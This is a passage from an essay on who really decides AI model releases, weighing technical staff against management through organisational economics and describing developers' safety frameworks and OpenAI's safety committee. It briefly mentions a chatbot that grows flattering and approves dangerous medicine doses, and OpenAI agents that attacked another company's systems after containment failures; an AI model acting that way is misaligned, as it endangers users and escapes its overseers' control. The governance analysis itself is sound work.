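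The reorganisation put the safety teams and research under one vice-president. Chen said it would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. On Aghion and Tirole's account, that could help, because people who help draw up a proposal have more influence than people who comment on it afterwards. But the vice-president may also settle disagreements before anyone more senior hears of them.

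The remaining factors are less favourable to the claim that technical staff decide on releases:

- A superior can build a reputation for not interfering, which encourages subordinates to take the initiative. But Aghion and Tirole expect her to hold back in small matters and step in on important ones, and the launch of a flagship model is about as important as a company's decisions get.
- Good measures of performance let a superior pay for results and stop checking. General Electric in the 1980s ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses in this way, while headquarters stayed closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. An AI developer is more like the second group. Sales figures arrive quickly, but nobody can easily measure the accidents that careful testing prevented.
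- Several superiors may each leave the checking to the others, especially if they share the profits. If they want different things, though, any one of them may use a veto, or a clever subordinate may play them off against each other. Aghion and Tirole leave the overall effect open.

OpenAI's testers have more than one superior in this sense. In 2024 the board's safety committee, which previously made recommendations, gained the authority to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. Whether this change adds to the testers' influence depends on whether the committee listens to them and how much it finds out for itself.

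### Galbraith's technostructure

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a bolder version of the argument thirty years before Aghion and Tirole, without a mathematical model. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he pointed out that designing a modern car takes knowledge of metallurgy, chemistry, engineering, procurement, marketing and other fields. A company can't count on finding one person who has mastered them all, so it hires ordinary people, trains each of them "narrowly and deeply", and combines what they know. Galbraith observed that the flights to the moon were also organized this way, rather than by an individual genius.

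Galbraith called everyone who brings specialised knowledge to these group decisions the "technostructure", and thought that it, rather than the management, was the brain of the company. *The Technostructure vs. Morgan's Metaphors* collects the main passages and compares the idea with a later one of the same name. Galbraith argued that an outsider who intervenes in such a group's decision always knows too little to do so other than arbitrarily. His example was Henry Ford, who had complete formal authority as the sole owner of the Ford company but still could not do without its specialists. Ford came to resent the organisation that ran the company. The firm lost large sums in the 1930s, its cars grew obsolete or eccentric, and after Ford's death a new manager had to rebuild the technostructure.

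In *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968), the political theorist Ralph Miliband attacked Galbraith for offering no concrete evidence that top managers merely gave formal approval to decisions made below them. Miliband thought experts work out how to carry out a policy but don't set it. He also cited a *Fortune* count in which one person or family held a controlling stake in about 150 of America's 500 largest industrial companies, though that bears more on owners than on experts. His distinction between policy and execution is the more useful objection, but the line is blurry in AI. If the policy is to make the assistant friendlier, whoever decides how much weight training gives to users' approval is only carrying it out, yet that choice may determine whether the assistant flatters people.

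Galbraith unintentionally supplied another objection. He thought the technostructure keeps its independence only while the company earns enough to finance itself. If the company is losing money and needs bankers to fund a new plant, they gain the right to ask questions and intervene. Writing on Digitopoly fifty years later (2017), the economist Joshua Gans judged that Galbraith had missed how far investors would organise. Big funds and private equity firms broke up the comfortable bureaucracies, and corporate technocrats did not end up running the American economy. Gans added that the big technology companies had been criticised for following their founders' ambitions instead of their shareholders' interests. Founder control is a third possibility, in which the technostructure does not rule either.

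Frontier developers don't seem to fit Galbraith's account well on this point. OpenAI's chief executive has made raising capital a main part of the job, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was reshaping its leadership ahead of an expected public share sale. A company that needs outside investors' money can't keep them out of its decisions, even though they may understand very little about language models.

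### Scarce talent

Scarcity is another reason to think that technical staff hold the power, and it would apply even if executives understood everything. Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, made this argument in *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary for the Brookings Institution. Few people can extend what the best models do, training more such people takes years, and every laboratory wants them. An accomplished technologist once told Bahat that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Some were earning $5 million a year or more. Bahat argued that losing staff could be fatal to an AI laboratory but not to a company like Airbnb, and concluded that the talent holds more power than the chief executives.

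Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) makes an earlier and more cautious form of the argument. Belfield used a definition under which a side has bargaining power if it can make a failed deal harm the other side while avoiding or withstanding the harm itself. Highly skilled staff who are hard to replace have a lot of this power. Belfield also listed weaknesses in their position. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements discouraged them from speaking even after they left. A growing supply of graduates, or a shift from research to more routine work, could also make them easier to replace.

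The power to resign differs from the kind of power Aghion and Tirole modelled, although they mention in a note that bargaining power and a wish to keep key staff can also affect who gets their way. An expert whose influence comes from information loses it once the executive learns the payoffs, but even an executive who knows what she wants has to reckon with a researcher who can resign and take a team along. However, staff can't threaten to resign over every disputed test result. The threat may work once, over something most colleagues care about, as when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed.

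Bahat concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets, which can run to billions of dollars for one model. He also concedes that some people have resigned after finding they couldn't change their company's direction, and others took their places. Most of his commentary is about what staff could do if they organised, such as electing a director to the board or forming a council to advise executives, and he thinks they have barely begun to use this potential. He is therefore arguing that technical staff could have the real say, more than showing that they have it now. He draws on his own experience as an investor, private conversations with executives who agreed, and responses from staff who read drafts, some of whom disagreed with parts.

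### Authority on loan

In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy rejected Aghion and Tirole's assumption that a superior can irrevocably give a subordinate the right to make a particular decision inside a firm. The boss can always overturn the subordinate's decision, and no court will enforce her promise not to. To give up the right permanently, she has to sell the division. Otherwise, the subordinate keeps it only as long as the boss gains more from keeping her promise than from breaking it.

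The earlier example shows how demanding this is. With congruence at 0.9 and an expert who works harder, delegating is worth 0.886 per decision to the executive and keeping authority is worth 0.848, so delegating gains her 0.038 each time. Occasionally she will know the payoffs and see that the expert has chosen the project that is worth nothing to her. Overruling him gains her 1 immediately, but if he never believes her promises again, she loses 0.038 on every later decision. If she discounts the future at a rate *r* per decision, those losses add up to 0.038/*r*. They exceed 1 only if *r* is below 3.8%, which means she must care about the next release almost as much as about this one.

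If one release is worth twice as much as usual, the limit falls to 1.9%. A developer that fears losing its lead this quarter, or is about to sell shares, may well discount the future more steeply than that. So technical staff could get their way on dozens of ordinary releases, come to believe the decision was theirs, and then be overruled on the most important one. Aghion and Tirole suggest something similar in their remarks on reputation.

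The reply works less well against authority that rests on the executive's ignorance. An executive who can't tell a bad proposal from a good one isn't tempted to overrule the bad one, and Baker, Gibbons and Murphy themselves showed that what a boss knows affects how tempting it is to break her word. But she can still hire a second expert to check the first, or move the work to people who see things more as she does. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* described a move of this kind in August 2026, though OpenAI disputes the account. The article also gave the argument for moving work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, which is that it brings the analysis closer to the engineering.

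Informal permissions are also easy to withdraw. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that conduct their colleagues had thought normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. The company alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

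### How to tell who decides

Aghion and Tirole admitted that real authority is hard to measure. They suggested asking people who has it, looking at who benefits from decisions, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. A salesperson who urgently needs a feature, for example, probably knows whom to ask. Courts sometimes also have to work out who really controlled a decision when they apportion blame for damage to outsiders.

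Counting accepted recommendations is the most tempting of these methods and the easiest to misread. Suppose that technical staff make twenty recommendations about releases in a year and management accepts them all. The staff may really be deciding. They and management may also want the same things, in which case nobody has found out what would happen if they disagreed. Or the staff may have dropped five other recommendations because they knew management would reject them. Aghion and Tirole warn about this last possibility and suggest correcting for it, but that requires records of what staff thought before they decided what was worth recommending.

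OpenAI's closure of its Sora video app in March 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether employees changed a decision or merely agreed with it. Employees had complained that the app was a drag on the company's computing resources, according to The Information, and Altman then told staff that OpenAI would wind it down. The closure cost the company a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. But OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and Google at the time, and management had its own reasons to want the computing resources back.

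Better evidence would come from a case in which management and technical staff had recorded different preferences beforehand. If management wanted to launch, technical staff advised against it, and the company waited, that would support the view that experts have the real say, especially if waiting was expensive. It would also help to know whether the executives understood the objection. If they did, the staff had either persuaded them or had bargaining power over them. Executives who gave way without understanding the objection were relying on the staff's judgement, as an uninformed executive does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

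## The case for leaving the decision with management

Perhaps technical staff shouldn't get their way on most releases, even if they do. People who want management to keep the decision make four arguments. A release decision draws on several kinds of knowledge, and no specialist has all of them. Someone has to settle disagreements between specialists. Whoever answers for the result should make the choice. And experts have interests of their own, such as seeing their work released.

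### What a specialist leaves out

The invented launch meeting, which so far has two testers and a vice-president, could also include a lawyer, a sales manager and someone from the policy team. The lawyer knows that the company's contract with a chain of hospitals promises that its assistant won't recommend doses. The sales manager knows that the hospitals switch to the new version on Wednesday. The person from the policy team points out that many people who ask a chatbot about medicines have no doctor to ask, so refusing all such questions would hurt them too. The contract makes the testers' forty transcripts more alarming, while a cap on conversation length starts to look better than either a launch or a delay.

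The vice-president knows less about each subject than the person who raised it, but is the only one whose job is to hear about all of them. *Why Managers Still Matter* (Foss and Klein, 2014) argues that managerial authority is still essential where decisions are urgent, where key knowledge sits with the management team, and where the parts of a company have to fit together. A frontier developer clearly has to coordinate its parts, since a launch needs the engineers, lawyers and sales staff ready on the same day. But its managers hold the key knowledge about strategy, money and customers, not about the model.

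Urgency is a more doubtful reason. strategy+business' *Can bossless management work?* quotes a passage from their later book saying that urgent decisions often go better when senior managers make them "without dialogue and consensus". Yet aircraft carriers let the most junior sailor halt flight operations in an emergency, because a plane on its final approach will hit whatever is in its way unless the nearest person can act. If a chatbot update doesn't ship on Monday, users keep the old version. The urgency there is commercial, and management knows most about that, but it has to weigh the harm of being late against the harm of being wrong.

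Foss and Klein think managers should stop prescribing methods and instead set the goals and principles that others apply. They accept that top managers can delegate even some of the rule-making. An executive who approved the safety framework and let the head of testing apply it would be following their advice. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethinking Hierarchy*, they add that no one choice of which decisions to delegate is best for every company.

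### When specialists disagree

Technical staff sometimes disagree. The two testers want three more weeks. A colleague who works on biological risks replies that the new version refuses dangerous requests more reliably than the old one, so each week of delay keeps the worse model in use. An engineer thinks the obvious fix would damage the model's answers about mental health. Each may be right, but none is an expert in weighing one danger against another.

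In *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, the economist Wouter Dessein modelled a committee whose members make proposals and argue about them before either a leader or a majority decides. Giving one member the final say reduces self-interested arguing, and this often leads to a better decision than a majority vote. Dessein also found that it may help to have someone other than the leader run the discussion, which protects the other members' right to speak. At a launch meeting, for example, the vice-president would still decide, but someone else would make sure that the testers had time to speak.

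Some practical evidence comes from companies that tried to do without bosses. Foss and Klein describe the shoe retailer Zappos, which introduced self-managing teams in 2013 and offered money to employees who preferred to leave. Nearly 20% took it, including almost 40% of the technology department, and the company quietly returned to a more conventional hierarchy. Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, let employees propose and run their own projects under a single management team. Five years later, its staff wanted stability and fair procedures back, even if they had to give up some freedom.

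Critics of flat structures chose these two cases, and they also name companies where such structures may work, such as Gore and Valve. Abolishing managers is also a much bigger step than letting the head of testing decide on a release. Still, the cases suggest that specialists often want someone to settle disputes, provided that person does it predictably.

### Why proposers shouldn't approve their own proposals

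Fama and Jensen start by asking who loses money when a decision goes badly. In a large company, the people who make decisions usually own little of it, so most of the gains and losses fall on shareholders. Managers may then serve themselves at the shareholders' expense. Jensen and Meckling had the same worry when they warned against giving decision rights to employees with aims of their own.

The remedy is to separate "decision management", which means proposing an action and carrying it out, from "decision control", which means approving the proposal and judging the results. Someone can manage one decision and control another, but shouldn't do both for the same decision. Accountants apply a simple version of this rule when they advise against having the same person send out bills and record payments.

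Researchers at an AI developer may have spent a year on a model. They want the world to see what they made, and they want users, promotions and perhaps a higher share price. Even if they are honest, they will tend to read an ambiguous test result generously. A person who hasn't spent a year on the model is more likely to ask for the test to be repeated.

Fama and Jensen accept that the same people may propose and approve decisions in a small firm where one or two people know everything relevant. Dividing those roles would waste their knowledge, so the better protection is for them to own the firm and bear the losses from their mistakes. Two friends who train a small model can reasonably propose and approve its release. This exception doesn't fit a frontier developer, because its knowledge is spread over thousands of people and much of its money comes from outsiders.

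Fama and Jensen's evidence is that organisations as different as big corporations, large law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and charities all separate the two roles and put some kind of board at the top. Even small nonprofits do so, although a single decision-maker would be simpler. Fama and Jensen infer that the separation helps organisations survive, because survivors are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs. That standard leaves out harm to third parties, so a company that saved money by exposing strangers to danger could meet it for years.

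The argument also supports management less than it first seems to. The separation rules out the product team as the judge of its own product, but it gives no reason to prefer a vice-president to independent testers. Fama and Jensen say that the knowledge needed to control decisions is spread through a complex organisation, so companies should delegate control as well. They value the information that colleagues easily pick up about each other's work. A testing group that had no part in building the model could therefore approve its release.

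Requiring different people to propose and approve a decision can even count against the vice-president. If top executives chose Monday as the launch date to beat a competitor, they proposed the launch, and somebody else should approve it. Fama and Jensen give that role to the board, which can dismiss top managers and should hear about their conduct from managers further down. Fama and Jensen expect a company to do worse when one executive is dominant enough to both propose and approve decisions.

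### What a biased expert will tell the boss

People who favor leaving the decision with management usually imagine an executive who listens to the experts and then decides. Economists have studied how much she would learn if the experts' aims differ from hers. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an expert who knows the facts sends a message to a boss, who acts on it. Nobody can check the message, and sending it has no direct effect on the expert's payoff.

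Suppose the decision is how long to keep testing, on a scale from no extra time (0) to ten more weeks (1). Every point on the scale is equally likely to be best for the company. The testers know the best point, but the executive doesn't. The testers want to overshoot it by *b*, their bias, so *b* = 0.1 means one week too many. The loss from an error is the square of its size.

If the executive delegates, the testers always overshoot by *b*, which costs *b*², or 0.01 when *b* is 0.1.

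If the executive keeps the decision, she can't take an exact answer at face value. Testers who thought she would believe them would add a week. She would expect that and subtract one, so they would add two, and soon the figure would mean nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that the expert ends up revealing only a range that contains the truth. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out that, in this example, each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.1, only two ranges fit, under three weeks and over three weeks. The executive picks the middle of whichever range she hears, which is a week and a half for "under three" and six and a half weeks for "over three".

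The testers now have no reason to mislead her about the range, because they can no longer exaggerate slightly, and exaggerating a lot would hurt them too. If three weeks is right, they want four, which is halfway between her two choices. If two weeks is right, they want three, which is much closer to a week and a half than to six and a half.

Let *N* be the number of ranges, which is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The executive's average cost from listening and then deciding is

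1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if all the ranges were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because they aren't.

| Extra weeks the testers want | Bias (*b*) | Messages (*N*) | Cost of delegating | Cost of listening, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
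| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least *b*², so the executive would do better to let the testers decide whenever they can tell her anything useful. Once *b* reaches 0.25, their advice carries no information, a limit that *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates from Sobel and Crawford. Even then, she should delegate until *b* passes about 0.29, where the loss from following the testers overtakes the loss from guessing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes more generally that a boss should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless their aims differ a lot relative to the boss's uncertainty.

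This is a problem for management's defenders, because the executive in the example is right to keep the decision only when she would ignore the testers anyway. The bias, like Jensen and Meckling's cost of differing aims, also measures departures from the company's interest, not the public's.

### Yes-or-no choices and franker experts

A release is often a yes-or-no choice, though, which changes the comparison. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied an expert who leans towards acceptance, as a product team might. In an invented example that fits their setup, a sound AI model earns the company 1 and a faulty one costs it 2, and before testing the two are equally likely. After testing, the team knows the chance that the model is sound, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The company should launch if that chance is at least two-thirds. A team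 that gains an extra 1 from a successful launch will recommend launching if the chance is at least one-half.

When the team recommends a launch, the executive knows only that the chance of the model being sound is between a half and one, or 75% on average. Launching is then worth 0.25 to the company (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2), so she agrees, and the result is the same as if the team had decided. But if the team gains more than 3 from success, it will recommend even models with less than a one-in-three chance of being sound, and on average its recommendations will lose money. The executive can refuse them all only if she has kept the decision. For yes-or-no choices of this kind, keeping the decision leaves her no worse off when the team's bias is small and protects her when it is large.

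Garfagnini and colleagues also found that an executive with her own evidence does better to ask the expert for a recommendation and then decide herself than to look at her evidence and hand the decision over. In their model, her evidence concerns the same question the expert is investigating. A customer's report of a fault fits that description better than a competitor's launch date does.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), workers also told managers more than the simplest version of the theory predicted. Managers chose among three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, but when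 interests clashed, they admitted it in only 2% to 12% of cases, depending on how common clashes were. Managers kept the decision 63% to 71% of the time, and this doesn't seem to have hurt their results much. When the experimenters set who would decide, leaving the decision with the manager did significantly better than giving it to the worker at a moderate risk of conflict, and the two did about equally well otherwise.

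The experiment also let managers delegate while ruling out particular projects. With a 40% risk of conflict, they delegated in 35% of their choices when they could rule out projects and in only 15% when they could not. An AI developer could similarly let its testers choose any delay of up to three weeks.

Language models revealed even more information. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the biased expert, and most reported the true figure plus their bias. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true figure.

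Another compromise is for management to let the experts choose but keep a veto, much like Fama and Jensen's approver. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the boss worse off than full delegation, unless the two sides' aims differ enormously. An expert who expects a veto may propose whatever will pass. But *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* found that a veto is better than full delegation when the threat of it stops the expert from proposing poor projects and such projects are common enough. A veto is therefore more useful to a developer whose teams would otherwise propose releasing almost any model than to one whose teams already drop weak ones.

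Management can also get better information by giving up some control. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) showed that an expert may give franker advice about one decision after gaining control of another, if the two decisions are complementary. A vice-president who let the testers decide what to test might get franker advice from them about whether to launch.

### Bosses who used to do the work

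The case for letting managers decide is stronger if they understand the technology. Amanda Goodall, a British management scholar, has spent years studying whether organisations do better under leaders who were once good at the organisation's main work.

In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), Goodall looked up the chief executives of the hospitals that a magazine ranked among America's hundred best in each of three specialties. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by other managers. But the study covered only top-ranked hospitals at a single point in time. Doctors may make hospitals better, or the best hospitals may find it easier to hire doctors as chief executives.

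Goodall's *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009) had a stronger design because it followed universities over time. On average, their research improved after they appointed an accomplished scholar as president. But a university that already planned to spend more on research might choose a scholar for that reason.

There is more data on job satisfaction. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, used surveys in which American and British employees reported, among other things, whether their boss could do their job if necessary. A boss's technical competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they examined. Among some people they followed in the same job, satisfaction rose when the supervisor's competence did. Much of this evidence relies on employees' opinions of their bosses, and satisfied employees may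 rate their bosses more generously. Foss and Klein cite research of this kind in defence of managers, though it only supports the case for competent ones. None of these studies measured whether expert leaders make better decisions about risks to outsiders.

Some frontier developers have expert leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structure of proteins. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, came from investing in start-ups. A chief executive who has trained large models can read a test report without help and notice an unfair comparison, so the testers have less to explain.

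But a researcher who becomes chief executive still wants to see the work released, and now also has a payroll to meet. Fama and Jensen's separation is weaker if the person approving a model feels like one of its authors.

An executive's expertise also goes out of date. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, when its best-known model, GPT-3, mostly continued pieces of text. Today's models learn a great deal through reinforcement learning and can work on a task for hours. Knowing how to tell a good experiment from a bad one should stay useful for decades, but familiarity with one model's quirks may be of little use once the next one arrives. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2015) found that the most successful Formula One team bosses were more likely to have started as drivers or mechanics than as managers or engineers with degrees. The cars had changed enormously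 since many of them raced, so detailed knowledge of the current car can't have been what helped them.

A former researcher at the launch meeting would probably understand the testers' worry faster than a former banker, but neither would know whether the new version approves dangerous doses more often than the old one. An executive could keep up by working with every new model, but would then have less time for lawyers, customers and investors. What an executive learns from those people is the main reason for leaving the decision with management.

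### Who pays for a bad release

According to the argument from accountability, whoever answers for a decision should make it. Otherwise a company would blame executives for choices they didn't make, and let people with little to lose take risks with everyone else's money. In *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, Bester (2005) argues formally that when a decision affects several members of an organisation and contracts can settle only who decides, the right to decide should go to the member with the most at stake.

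If the people who bear the consequences of a decision should make it, management has a stronger claim than a tester. After a failed launch, the tester may lose a bonus, but the chief executive may lose a job and a reputation. Yet Fama and Jensen's theory starts from the observation that top managers bear only a small part of the financial results of their decisions. Shareholders bear most of them, and can lose no more than they invested. The user who takes a double dose of heart medicine also bears the consequences, but is outside the company.

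Suppose a launch would earn a company $500 million but carries a 10% chance of a fault that does $10 billion of harm. Through lawsuits and lost customers, the company would bear a fifth of that cost. Its expected loss is $200 million, so it gains by launching, even though the expected harm to everyone is $1 billion. An executive who owns 1% of the company expects to gain $5 million and lose $2 million. Launching would stop being profitable only if the company had to pay for at least half of the harm. If its share exceeded what the company was worth, it couldn't pay in full.

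Boeing's 737 MAX shows who can bear the consequences when a product fails. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and most of that went to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him.

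So management did face some consequences. Muilenburg lost his job, and Boeing's shareholders lost far more than the settlement. One case can't show what usually happens, but accountability was in some ways easier here because investigators can trace a plane crash to a faulty system. If a chatbot agrees with a wrong dose and the user dies at home, perhaps nobody will connect the death with the decision to release the chatbot, and the people who made that decision will face no consequences.

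Testers wouldn't be held responsible for that death either, so giving them the decision wouldn't correct the incentive. Making executives personally liable would strengthen the incentive to prevent such deaths, as would making the company pay for more of the harm. Until a change like that is made, users' safety depends partly on whether the person deciding cares about it, and being an executive doesn't ensure that.

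## Who can stop a release, and the case for an outside check

The company could let the vice-president in the invented meeting keep the right to decide on Monday's launch and still give somebody else the right to refuse it. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors, most of them from medicine and public health, argued for such a right.

### Building, checking and stopping

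Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build an AI system, the ability to check it, and the authority to stop it. They write that companies currently build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but can't stop anything. Control, in their sense, requires identifiable people who can notice a serious problem, challenge the decision, and block or interrupt the action in time to make a difference. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act.

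The power to stop a release matters most when nobody can reverse the release. If testers confirm a week after launch that the chatbot approves dangerous doses, the company can withdraw the update, though some users will already have followed the chatbot's advice. If the company had let the public download the model, it couldn't take the model back.

The paper's main argument is that companies lose control by delegating it one step at a time until nobody can refuse. This can happen without bad intentions. Each company can slow itself down but not its competitors, so each moves faster than any of them thinks wise.

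Many companies would say that someone can already stop a release, and Rosenbacke and colleagues set out what a company must show to be believed. It must name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a number that outsiders can measure, and show that somebody has used or tested the stop under independent observation. A company might name its head of testing, say that this person has been able to stop launches since 1 March, and report that management changed eleven of forty release plans after a challenge. If nobody has ever used or tested the stop, the company should say so. The number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops can mean either careful checkers or careless builders.

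They also want the company to record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still undo the decision. The company would keep the objectors' names confidential but disclose who overruled them. After a bad release, a review would judge how that person made the decision rather than the outcome. This helps with a difficulty in Jensen and Meckling's control system. A company may never learn what a withheld model would have done, but it can check whether the tester who held it back disclosed the evidence and stated the uncertainty.

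### When one "no" is enough

If any station can hold a launch, as in the paper's rocket countdown, adding stations catches more dangers but also causes more needless delays. Suppose that each station, independently of the others, would hold 30% of dangerous launches and 5% of sound ones. Ten stations would then hold 97% of dangerous launches (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but also 40% of sound ones (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

If one launch in fifty is dangerous, going from one station to ten causes about 26 needless delays for each extra dangerous launch the company prevents. Those delays are easy to justify if each lasts two days and the danger is that people die, but much harder to justify if each lasts three weeks and the danger is an embarrassing headline.

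The figures also hold only if the stations don't share the same blind spot. If all ten rely on one test report and have got used to a flattering chatbot, the tenth adds almost nothing. Engineers on the space shuttle came to accept damaged seals, and for years they would have answered "go" from every station. This is a good reason to give at least one veto to someone from outside.

*Who Can Say No?* illustrates its proposals with fifty older arrangements, from football referees to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the factory. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't present these as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI, and they include several that failed. They concede that no theory they cite shows their measures will work, and that a complex failure won't always trace back to one person. Too much personal exposure can also make people choose whatever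 is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They assume that engineers have the technical means to shut a system down. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies doing more of it.

### Who decides at six developers

Developers' safety frameworks are the main public record of who may decide on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which can include approval, further testing or stronger safeguards. Company leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

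For the other companies, the best comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation SaferAI. The table gives the roles under the 2025 versions of the frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026, so its row describes the earlier rules. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its April 2025 version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

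| Developer and version | Who advises | Who decides | Role of the board or another body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No standing group described | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | No board committee described |
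| Microsoft, 2025 | No standing group described | Senior executives with delegated authority | Internal audit under general company rules |
| Meta, 2025 | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | No board committee described |
| xAI, August 2025 | No standing group described | Left vague | No board committee described |

None of these frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues describe them, gives a technical group below the board a veto that management can't overrule. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, came closest, because the role included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. But it was unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, received the deployment decision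 and its supporting evidence before the company went ahead. Outside these six, the chip maker NVIDIA mentions risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene" but doesn't specify who they are.

At most of these companies, a tester who wants to stop a launch has to persuade an executive. OpenAI is the exception on paper, because its board committee can overrule the executives.

### OpenAI's safety committee

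The Safety and Security Committee's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for twenty concessions. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. These terms appear in a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

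The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. He reported no pushback. By the standard in *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI does better than any other developer in the table can show from its framework, because it has a named chair, a count of formal requests and evidence that the committee has delayed releases. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented anything serious.

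Not For Private Gain argues that the committee probably can't keep up with the company. Its members serve part-time, and there was no public sign that they had dedicated staff to help them oversee it. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the board of the company it was supposed to control. Two new directors ran companies that were large enough customers of OpenAI to be listed on its website. It was also unclear whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026.

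The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is a safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under two administrations. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, which reduces the overlap, and he gives the committee another member who can read a technical report without help. But the committee still depends on staff to report problems with a particular model, such as its becoming agreeable after fifteen exchanges, because a part-time director can't learn this from general expertise.

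The framework was tested when OpenAI built a model called Astra. The *Preparedness Framework* defines two danger levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model the company had put at that level. The company had already paused some training and evaluation on its own authority as the model approached the threshold, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

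OpenAI had intended to work out the safeguards for Critical models before it built one. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI had not done so and was improvising the safeguards when it needed them. If a rule leaves the safeguards for later, an adviser has little to cite in an argument with management.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European law. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation, with some practices that go beyond the law. Breaking the newer framework can bring penalties in California of up to $1 million per violation. But according to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the job it has under the older one, which is to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. The group's role therefore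 rests mainly on the *Preparedness Framework*, which has less legal backing.

### How the frameworks scored

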